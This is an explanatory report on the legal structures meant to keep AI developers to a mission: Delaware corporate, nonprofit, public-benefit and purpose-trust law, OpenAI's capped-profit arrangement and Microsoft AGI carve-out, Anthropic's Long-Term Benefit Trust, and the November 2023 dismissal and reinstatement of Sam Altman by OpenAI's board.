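# Nonprofit control and benefit trusts as custodians of transformative AI

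## What a custodian body is and the law it rests on

A custodian body is an organisation that holds power over a company to keep it to a stated mission. Two leading developers of artificial intelligence have one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a charitable nonprofit, which took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees. Neither body has shareholders, and each can choose directors of the company it oversees.

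The arrangement responds to a funding problem. Both companies are trying to build AI that could do most of the work people now do. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it expects an "era where transformative AI exerts tremendous and potentially decisive influence". Such systems need more chips, data centres and electricity than donations cover. Investors will pay for them, but shareholders usually get to choose a company's directors. A founder may think that some decisions about very powerful AI should go against the investors' interest, such as holding back a model that would sell well. That founder has to raise money from investors without giving them all the power that normally comes with it, and American law offers several ways to try to do this.

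### How control of a company works

Many large American companies, including OpenAI's business and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose law sets the default rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section, the board manages the company or directs the people who do. Stockholders (shareholders) elect the directors for one-year terms unless the company has staggered the terms, as the court in *Roven v. Cotter* explained. Each share carries one vote by default, and holders of a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove a director without giving a reason. The board appoints the chief executive and other officers unless the bylaws set another method.

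Even an owner with most of the votes cannot appoint a new chief executive directly, and must instead elect directors who will. *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015), a legal commentary, describes a Delaware case in which a majority owner tried to bypass the board and failed.

So control of a company depends on the vote for directors, and the holder of that vote need not own much of the company. The Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock* allows a company to issue several classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. The company's charter (its founding document, or certificate of incorporation) can reserve the election of particular directors to one class, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Founders of technology companies use such classes to stay in charge after selling most of the shares. If the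 company also issues non-voting stock, insiders can keep control "regardless of the level of economic ownership", as the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote in *Colon v. Bumble Inc* (2023).

Delaware law allows a company to separate voting power from financial interest almost completely. The leading case is *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), which concerned the supermarket company Giant Food. Two families, the Cohens and the Lehrmans, each elected two of its four directors. To prevent deadlock, they created a single share with a face value of $10 that elected a fifth director. The share paid no dividends, and its holder would receive only the $10 if the company closed. The company's lawyer, Joseph Danzansky, held it for nearly fifteen years without having to break a tie. In 1964 the board made Danzansky president by three votes to two, over the Lehrman side's opposition, and Jacob Lehrman sued. The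 Supreme Court of Delaware upheld the share, ruling that Delaware law permits stock with "voting rights only", even if there is just one share and it is worth almost nothing. Anthropic's trustees hold stock based on the same principle.

Giant's charter also let the company buy the share back for $10 if four of the five directors agreed, so the two families could abolish their tie-breaker whenever they both wanted to. The durability of a special share therefore depends on the charter's terms for ending it. The Delaware Code gives a class of stock a separate vote on charter amendments that would harm its powers, but this does little to protect a holder if the original charter already let the company end the share.

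The second limit is that directors owe legal duties and do not simply carry out the wishes of whoever elected them. These duties depend on the company's legal form, which is why that form matters so much. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), by the Delaware corporate lawyers Robert Greco and Wilson Guarnera, explains that directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the greatest long-term value for the stockholders and may consider other groups only as a means to that end. Even if a custodian body elected every director of such a company, those directors would still owe their duty to the investors.

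### The charitable nonprofit

A nonprofit corporation has no investors. It may not issue stock, pay dividends or distribute profit to the people who control it, and it must spend what it earns on its charitable purpose. Carlson and Calder (2018) call this the nondistribution constraint in *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*, a chapter of the handbook for state attorneys general. The constraint allows reasonable pay, though they admit that no clear line separates a generous salary from a disguised share of the profits.

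The ban protects the mission from investors, but it also leaves the nonprofit with no shares to sell them. A nonprofit that needs a lot of capital can get around this by controlling a separate business that sells shares, which is roughly what OpenAI did when it capped its investors' returns.

Carlson and Calder list three duties of nonprofit directors: care (informing themselves before deciding), loyalty (putting the organisation's interests before their own) and obedience (following the law and the organisation's mission). Some scholars doubt that obedience is a separate duty, though the legal scholar Linda Sugin has argued that it is. The question may make little practical difference in Delaware, because its Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets".

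Sugin notes that a director can sue to hold fellow directors to their duties, but donors and the people a charity serves generally cannot, and courts dismiss many cases because the person suing lacks standing, the legal right to bring the claim. In most states, enforcement falls almost entirely to the state attorney general, who can go to court to stop acts outside the charity's purpose, remove directors, or dissolve the corporation, but cannot run the charity day to day. The model statute that most states have adopted in some version also requires a nonprofit to notify the attorney general before it merges or sells significant assets, so the attorney general will normally know about a big restructuring in advance.

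The Attorney General has strong powers over charities, but is one busy official. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, Delaware's Attorney General argued that it was unfair to make a charity's beneficiaries depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law places that burden on the Attorney General, and that an Attorney General who does not challenge a transaction has in effect approved it on the beneficiaries' behalf.

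In that case, the Kirby family's foundation had members who elected the directors and also chose new members. Its charter required at least three members. Fred Kirby carried on as the only one for eleven years, then appointed his wife and children, told nobody for two years, and removed his siblings from the board. The judges agreed that the eleven years had violated the charter and thought that a timely lawsuit would have succeeded. But Kirby had filled the vacancies by the time anyone sued, so the court had nothing left to order and he stayed. The foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million, and the court found no financial harm to it. The case suggests that courts will protect a charity's money and purpose much more readily than anyone's idea of who should be in charge of it.

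### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with stock, dividends and investors, but the law changes one of the directors' duties. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the company's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, and its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The statute does not weight or rank the three.

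The law also requires little disclosure. At least every two years, the company must report to its stockholders on how it has promoted the benefit, but the board sets the objectives and chooses how to measure progress. The company need not publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its own charter or bylaws require that.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the company's shares. If the stock trades on a national exchange, the threshold falls to $2 million of stock when that is less than 2%, as it is for any company worth more than $100 million. Plaintiffs suing a private company worth $1 trillion would therefore need $20 billion of stock, but only $2 million, or 0.0002% of the shares, if the company were listed.

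Members of the public cannot sue a PBC's directors for giving too little weight to the public's interests. The statute provides that a director owes no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by what the company does. Someone injured by a product can still bring an ordinary injury claim. The rule is understandable, because almost any decision by a large company affects somebody badly, and directors who owed everyone an enforceable duty would face a lawsuit whatever they decided. But it means that only people with money in the company can enforce a PBC's public purpose.

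Even a stockholder with standing to sue would find it hard to win. The law treats directors as having done their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the charter provides otherwise, when directors without a conflict fail to balance interests as required, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so the company can shield them from paying damages.

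The Court of Chancery first applied these rules to the sale of control of a PBC in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*, which Greco and Guarnera recount. MPower Financing, a PBC, was running out of cash and about to breach its loan terms. A committee of independent directors hired advisers, looked for other offers, and then accepted new money from two existing lenders, whose share of the common stock rose from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must get the best price reasonably available. The court held that this rule does not apply to a PBC, because focusing only on price would contradict the duty to balance. It dismissed the case because the plaintiffs accepted that the committee was independent and challenged only its search for a better deal.

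The ruling gives a mission-minded board real freedom. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could have weighed other considerations against the price. They would not have been required to refuse, though, and a board that cared only about the price could probably have sold too, as long as it kept a careful record of its balancing. The PBC form mostly allows directors to favor the mission rather than requiring them to. MPower's fate also shows that a public purpose in the charter does not stop whoever supplies the money from gaining control of a company that is short of it.

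The PBC form is still untested under the pressures that a leading AI company faces. The other PBCs with publicly traded shares, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are few and far smaller. Unless the charter provides otherwise, investors still elect the directors who do the balancing.

### The purpose trust

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people, who can take them to court if they misuse it. A purpose trust serves a purpose instead of particular people. Judges traditionally refused to recognise such a trust unless its purpose was charitable, because it had no identifiable beneficiary. Delaware and some other states have changed this by statute. The law firm Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) lists some of the uses: maintaining a collection of cars or guns, maintaining a cryogenically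 preserved person or animal, and, increasingly, looking after a business. A trust that looks after a business can hold the special class of stock that elects the company's directors.

Trustees could do as they liked if a trust had no beneficiary to complain, so Delaware law provides for a person called an enforcer. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* rewrote the rules on enforcers in August 2025 for both new and existing trusts. The document that sets up the trust can name an enforcer. If it names none, or the last one can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. A person with an interest in the trust's purpose may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but "a general public interest" is not enough. The document may also give one person or group the exclusive right to enforce the trust.

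This is an awkward fit for a trust whose purpose is to benefit humanity, because almost everyone's interest in that purpose is a general public one. The attorney general represents the public's interest in charities, but has no comparable role by default if the trust is not charitable. Enforcement therefore depends almost entirely on whom the drafters chose to give that power. Anthropic's drafters chose the company itself and groups of large, long-standing stockholders, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust. The trustees may have to resist the commercial interests of these same parties.

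The purpose is fairly hard to change. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts* (2023) allows changes only through a court procedure or a formal agreement among the parties to the trust. Under the 2025 act, any serving enforcers must consent to such an agreement, or at least not object, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise.

### Authority on paper, authority in practice, and representation

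All of this law concerns formal authority, which is what the governing documents let a body do. Practical authority is what the body can do without staff, investors or partners making the decision fail. For example, a trust might elect most of the directors of a ferry company, and the charter might give those directors formal authority to keep the whole fleet in port for safety repairs at the height of summer. They do so, but the captains threaten to leave for a rival and the bank refuses to renew the company's loan. The directors have so little practical authority that the ferries are sailing again within a week.

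Economists have studied a close relative of this gap. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and they trace the difference to information. In their model a principal, such as a board, can overrule an agent, such as a chief executive. The principal learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. An informed principal picks the project she likes best, worth *B* to her. An uninformed one does better to accept what an informed agent proposes, which is worth on average only a fraction α of *B*. Leaving aside the cost of finding things out, the principal can expect

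*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

For example, if a board has the final say on every decision but understands only one in ten, and the executive independently understands eight in ten, the board makes the choice itself 10% of the time and rubber-stamps the executive's choice 72% of the time. In the remaining 18% of cases, neither knows enough to decide and nothing happens.

How much a board's ignorance matters depends on α, which measures how far the board and management want the same things. When α is close to 1, the board loses almost nothing by approving whatever management proposes. But a custodian body exists for the occasions when α is low because the profitable course conflicts with the mission, and on those occasions its ignorance does serious harm. Aghion and Tirole also find that the agent gains real control when the principal has too much to oversee, when a decision is urgent, and when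 several principals must all agree before they can step in. Part-time trustees who oversee a fast-moving technical company are likely to face at least the first two conditions.

The ferry directors had a different problem. They knew what they wanted, but other people could make it impractical to carry out. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an informed principal gets her way, and the paper only briefly mentions a variant in which unhappy subordinates quit. Practical authority therefore involves more than their "real authority". A body must know enough to disagree with the executives, and enough people must then go along with its decision.

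Whom a body represents is a separate question from how much authority it has. A body can have ample formal and practical authority yet answer to no one outside itself, or be fully representative but powerless. The ferry trust might have cared about the passengers' safety, and might even have won, without any passenger having a say in who the trustees were. Similarly, the court held that the Kirby foundation's controllers must manage it for its beneficiaries, but the members chose their own successors and the beneficiaries had no say. When the beneficiary is humanity, the law described here provides no electorate and lets hardly anyone go to court on humanity's behalf, apart from an attorney general acting for a charity.

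## 2015 to 2019: OpenAI's nonprofit and the cap on investors' returns

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity that ran a research laboratory and had no business attached to it. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) justified this choice by saying that researchers with no duty to earn a return could concentrate on what was good for everyone. The co-chairs were Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Musk told Altman by email that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and Musk's draft of it conceded that the pay was low by the standards of the field. The emails appear in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of exhibits from the lawsuit Musk later brought against OpenAI.

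In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman proposed to Musk that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including the two of them and Bill Gates, decide how to use it in doubtful cases. Altman thought that whoever ran the laboratory should probably not sit on that governing board, though by 2019 he was doing both. In October he suggested a safety board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November Musk suggested two different legal forms, a pure charity in one email and an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it in another.

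### Why donations fell short

The first funders, who included Musk, Altman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business, pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI received much less. OpenAI (2024) counts $137 million in cash, plus computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from the cloud businesses of Microsoft and Google. Musk testified in 2026 that he had given $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. OpenAI had not expected to need the full pledge soon. Its tax returns, among the exhibits that The Verge lists, record about $13 million of revenue and 52 employees in 2016, and about $33 million and 99 employees in 2017.

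OpenAI's leaders had assumed that progress would come mainly from top researchers' ideas, until experiments showed how much it depended on computing power. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the board concluded in 2018 that donations could not pay for enough computers, or for the engineers whom richer companies also wanted. OpenAI was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019 it estimated that this would cost about $10 billion, more than seventy times the cash it had received in donations.

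That estimate has held up well as an argument for outside capital. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft alone had invested about $13 billion by early 2023. Altman told a conference in October 2019 that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (quoted in Vanian, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, 2019). He has also said that OpenAI first asked the public sector for money and found no interest.

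The founders began discussing a for-profit company in the summer of 2017, but the talks failed over control. One proposal gave Musk 51.2% of the equity and about 11% each to Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Musk also wanted the right to appoint four directors. Brockman and Sutskever objected that the plan could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk told them to continue as a nonprofit or go off on their own, and left the board in February 2018.

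OpenAI needed capital, and at least one founder also hoped to get rich. *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an online summary of the court filings, quotes Brockman's private notes from September 2017, which include the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk relied on such notes to argue that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity. The court never settled whether they had. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), a jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims.

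### The parts of the 2019 structure

In August 2018 Altman sent Musk the terms of OpenAI LP, a new limited partnership for investors. OpenAI formed it that September, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), and announced it in March 2019. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners put in money and share the profits but do not manage it. This separates money from control by default, whereas a corporation needs special classes of stock to do so.

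The nonprofit at the top of the structure, OpenAI, Inc., had eight board members when OpenAI (2019) announced the partnership. Three were employees: Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, the chairman and chief technology officer; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other five were Hoffman, Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis.

The nonprofit controlled the general partner. OpenAI's announcement calls the nonprofit itself the general partner, but TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* says the general partner was a separate company, OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned. Either way, the nonprofit's directors had the final say over the business.

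OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company, employed most of the staff, about 100 people. The nonprofit transferred substantially all of its intellectual property to the company and received two financial interests in exchange. One was a capped stake, set by an independent valuation at the fair value of the transferred assets. The other was the residual, the profit left after everyone else had reached their caps. The nonprofit kept its power over the company but now relied on the company's staff to do the research.

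The limited partners were investors and employees. The first round raised over $100 million from Khosla Ventures, Hoffman's charitable foundation and others. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 on separate terms. Employees also received capped equity, because OpenAI wanted to offer something like the shares start-ups use to attract engineers.

In early 2023, OpenAI turned the partnership into a limited liability company and moved the investors' interests into another, OpenAI Global, LLC, whose operating agreement then set the rules. A holding company for the nonprofit, employees and other investors owned most of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft had a minority interest. The nonprofit still controlled the whole group through OpenAI GP LLC.

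### The rules meant to protect the mission

OpenAI opened its 2018 investor terms with a large purple box warning investors that they could lose everything and would be wise to treat the money "in the spirit of a donation". It also warned that it might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research. Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting that OpenAI's duty to its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, came before their own financial interests. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2025), a letter from critics of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the later operating agreement also put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

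On paper this was stronger than the balancing duty in a public benefit corporation, which does not put the mission first. OpenAI could go further because Delaware lets the members of a partnership or limited liability company contract out of most of the duties that managers would otherwise owe them. Under the 2018 terms, the nonprofit directors' duties ran "exclusively to the Nonprofit". The clause mainly protected the board from investors, who would have had little basis for a lawsuit if it delayed a profitable model on safety grounds. But investors had no reason to sue if the board released a model too early, so that lawsuit would have been left to an attorney general acting for the charity.

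Two more rules addressed directors' financial interests. Only a minority of the board could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any time, which meant at most three people on a board of eight. When the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, only directors without such stakes could vote. OpenAI stated in its announcement that this rule covered decisions about payouts to investors and employees. If three of the eight directors had held stakes, the other five would have decided whether to pay dividends or spend the money on safety research.

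As published, the rules covered stakes in the partnership but not other ties. Altman held no equity, so he could vote on payouts to investors even though, as chief executive, he had to raise money from them. Hoffman had joined Microsoft's board in 2017 and sat on OpenAI's from 2019 to 2023, while Microsoft became by far OpenAI's largest investor. The stake rule alone did not require him to step aside from decisions about Microsoft, though ordinary conflict-of-interest law could have.

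People who later fought over OpenAI's restructuring agreed that the 2019 arrangement mattered. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* treats the arrangement's safeguards as the way to keep the charitable purpose first. OpenAI's 2025 letter quotes a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, in which former employees called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard".

### How the cap worked

Each limited partner agreed in advance on a maximum payout, usually set as a multiple of the sum invested. An investor who put in *I* with a multiple of *m* could receive at most *mI*, and any return above that went to the nonprofit.

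OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. *Profit or Purpose?*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, gives the example of a $10 million investment, which could return at most $1 billion. If the stake earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would gain nothing from the cap. If it earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

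OpenAI expected to give later investors lower multiples, and it did. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public statements, quotes Altman in 2021 describing the cap as "single digits now" and notes that OpenAI negotiated each cap with the investor. Employees who joined earlier also had higher caps, according to the speaker in a Stanford talk that STVP published as *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024). The firmest numbers are in the summary of filings from Musk's lawsuit. Microsoft's three ceilings add up to $92 billion, which matches the target that Bloomberg reported from the trial.

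| Holder | Date | Invested | Multiple | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round investors | 2019 | Over $100 million | 100 | Over $10 billion |
| Microsoft | July 2019 | $1 billion | 20 | $20 billion |
| Microsoft | March 2021 | $2 billion | 6 | $12 billion |
| Microsoft | January 2023 | $10 billion | 6 | $60 billion at first |
| Employees' holding company | January 2023 | Not applicable | Not applicable | $150 billion |

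The multiples fell, but the amounts invested grew much faster. Microsoft's sixfold cap in 2023 was about six times as large in dollars as the hundredfold cap on the entire first round. The caps in the table total a little over $252 billion, consistent with the "north of $250 billion" in the court record. The nonprofit could earn something earlier from its own capped stake, but its residual claim, which was meant to bring AGI's wealth to humanity, would have paid nothing until the other holders had received about $250 billion.

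The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the hundredfold cap by 20% a year from 2025. The court filings confirm such an increase only for Microsoft's 2023 investment, whose $60 billion ceiling on returns was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. They do not show that the first-round cap rose as well.

The 20% annual increase matters a great deal even if it applied only to Microsoft. Five increases would have raised a $60 billion ceiling to about $149 billion, and ten would have raised it to about $372 billion. Once the increases began, Microsoft's stake could catch up with its ceiling only by growing faster than 20% a year. But the increases had little time to compound, because OpenAI replaced capped returns with ordinary shares in October 2025.

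### The AGI carve-out

Under a 2019 agreement, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology, but only technology short of AGI. Fortune (2019) quotes Brockman defending the deal on the grounds that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology and would refuse if a licence went against its mission.

OpenAI's description of its structure, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, gave the nonprofit's board the power to determine when OpenAI had attained AGI and excluded such a system from Microsoft's intellectual property licences and other commercial terms. Microsoft could use what OpenAI built until the board made that finding, after which it would have no right to what might be the most important system. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says a declaration of AGI would end Microsoft's access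 altogether, but OpenAI's wording excludes the AGI system and does not mention older models.

Few investors accept a contract that lets the other side decide when their rights end. The carve-out gave the charity's directors formal authority over the technology they were meant to look after, and Microsoft gave up nothing in the years before AGI. It also let Altman and Brockman take a large company's money while maintaining that no company would own the result.

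The board would have found the power hard to use. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and a model might do so at writing software long before it could run a hospital ward. Reasonable directors could disagree by years about when a system had met the definition, and they would have depended on OpenAI's staff for the evidence. Microsoft also supplied the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models, so a declaration would have caused a dispute with a partner that OpenAI could not easily replace. OpenAI's employees and other investors were not neutral either, since they stood to gain if Microsoft lost its claim early.

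From October 2025, the carve-out required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. In April 2026, the two companies made their remaining payments independent of technical progress, which the software developer Simon Willison took to mean that the clause was dead.

### Whether the cap would have changed anything

OpenAI defended the cap partly as a way to share wealth. It expected AGI to create far more value than the company would owe to investors and staff, with the rest going to the nonprofit. Altman also argued that the cap would improve the company's behaviour. In a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*, he said that companies trying to increase a number without limit can do strange things even when well-meaning people run them, and that nobody building very powerful AI should have an incentive to maximise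 profit indefinitely.

Others doubted that the cap made much difference. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Human-Centered Open AI Gives Up Nonprofit Status* (2019) complained that OpenAI had "switched sectors willy-nilly". Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, read the 2018 terms and called them a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" whose investors would care about their returns. The arithmetic supports him. To return a hundredfold, an investment has to grow by about 58% a year for ten years, or about 26% a year for twenty. Very few investments ever do, so in most futures a cap that high would move almost no money from investors to the charity.

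Altman replied that a company with powerful AI would find the cap "somewhat trivial to hit". That is a fair point about sharing wealth, since OpenAI designed the cap for the unlikely future in which it succeeded completely. But the reply is much weaker on how a company would behave before then. Investors want more profit until they reach the cap, which might not happen until after the company has decided how fast to build AGI and how carefully to test it.

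OpenAI's next steps fit the sceptics' view. In March 2019 it planned to work only on new technology, and hoped to work out how to make money after it had created safe AGI. By 2020, by its own account, it had to show that it could earn revenue before AGI to raise more capital, so it built its first product. That September Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model. Altman told Musk that OpenAI could not compete with Google's DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft still seemed the way to get them "with the least compromise". The cap did not reduce this pressure, which came from the need to raise more money.

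It was also unclear whether the rules would last. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) asked what would stop the cap from rising from 100 times an investment to 1,000, and what would prevent OpenAI from moving further towards being an ordinary business. In its announcement, OpenAI had promised to keep to the mission but said that the structure might need updating. According to the court filings, Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft in February 2022. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control", because a charity that controls an increasingly commercial company risks breaking the tax rules against serving private interests.

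## November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used its most important power by dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. By Tuesday night he had the job back, and three of the four directors responsible were leaving the board. Much of the evidence about why this happened emerged only in 2026, when directors and executives testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

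### Who could dismiss Altman

The board had six members by then. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner was an AI policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever has testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but didn't think it feasible until several directors left in quick succession and Altman could no longer count on a friendly majority. A majority required four votes, so the three outside directors needed Sutskever to vote with them.

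The board did not need anyone else's permission to dismiss Altman (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*). Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. It did have a veto over some "Major Decisions", according to GeekWire, a technology news site whose reporter read more than 200 exhibits from the lawsuit. GeekWire's examples are changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, mergers and dissolution, but not the choice of a chief executive.

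Nonprofit law also gave the directors formal authority to dismiss the chief executive. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities, and that a board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. The law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI also found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion".

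### The reasons the directors gave

The board's announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. On Sunday the directors added that his lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" (quoted by Field in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). Neither statement gave an example. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, senior executives pressed for one, and at one meeting told the directors to explain themselves or resign within 30 minutes, or the executive team would quit.

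The examples came out over the next two and a half years. Toner said in a podcast interview that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Altman answered in court filings that the product was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months, though he probably did not email the directors about that particular release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that he did not tell the board about a Microsoft test of GPT-4 in India that lacked the safety committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million Startup Fund. He said he did not benefit from it.

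Some of the strongest complaints came from within management. Sutskever sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. The memo relied heavily on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In recorded testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". Toner testified that no single act had led to the dismissal and described a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty, Robertson and Lopatto reported from the courtroom.

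Toner had said in December 2023 that the issue was trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023), and the outside review reached the same conclusion. But the two are hard to separate, because some of what Altman allegedly hid or misstated concerned safety checks. Outside directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive, so an executive who controls what they hear can weaken a board without changing its legal powers. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and if those doubts were justified, the board could not have supervised the company's work on safety or anything else.

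Much of the evidence was second-hand, though, which was a serious weakness. Sutskever believed what Murati told him and did not check it with the other people his memo named. One allegation was that Altman had wrongly told colleagues that a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review. When a lawyer later asked Sutskever whether the model had gone through one, he did not know. He said the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

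### From Friday to Tuesday

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and told Murati that night that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was dismissed. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of others. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman that they would follow. McCauley testified that she had heard the two men were calling staff to say, "There's been an evil coup."

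On Friday, the nonprofit lost a few senior researchers by holding firm and risked losing many more. The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her reply was a reasonable description of a charity's duties, though staff may have found it shocking. The nonprofit existed to make sure that AGI benefited everyone, and its directors could in principle sacrifice the company for that purpose. Sutskever has said that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would have been right, but that this was not such a case.

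Her argument also assumed that the work would stop, or at least slow down, if the company collapsed. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft put the cost of absorbing the team at about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged at trial that the offer ran to as much as $29 billion. Investors were then about to buy OpenAI shares at an $86 billion valuation, so Microsoft expected to get most of OpenAI's staff for about a third of what the company was valued at.

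Sutskever testified that the directors discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea but remembered the other directors being much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision. It replaced Murati, who by then wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. That night Nadella publicly offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, promised to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who applied there instead.

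Microsoft's offer meant that most of OpenAI's researchers could carry on together, still under Altman, at a company whose directors answered to its shareholders. If the researchers had scattered among several employers, OpenAI's directors could at least have argued that they had slowed down a project they no longer trusted. But Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Nadella said at trial that the technology would not simply have disappeared if OpenAI had imploded, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. If the researchers had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have kept full legal control of a company with almost no staff. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission and made the staff's threats to leave much more credible, as Luciano-Adams (2026)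 reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*.

Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He called hiring the team "definitely not my preferred thing", but thought losing them to a competitor would be worse. His account is believable, since Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and would do better if it survived. Microsoft could put great pressure on the board simply by protecting its own interests.

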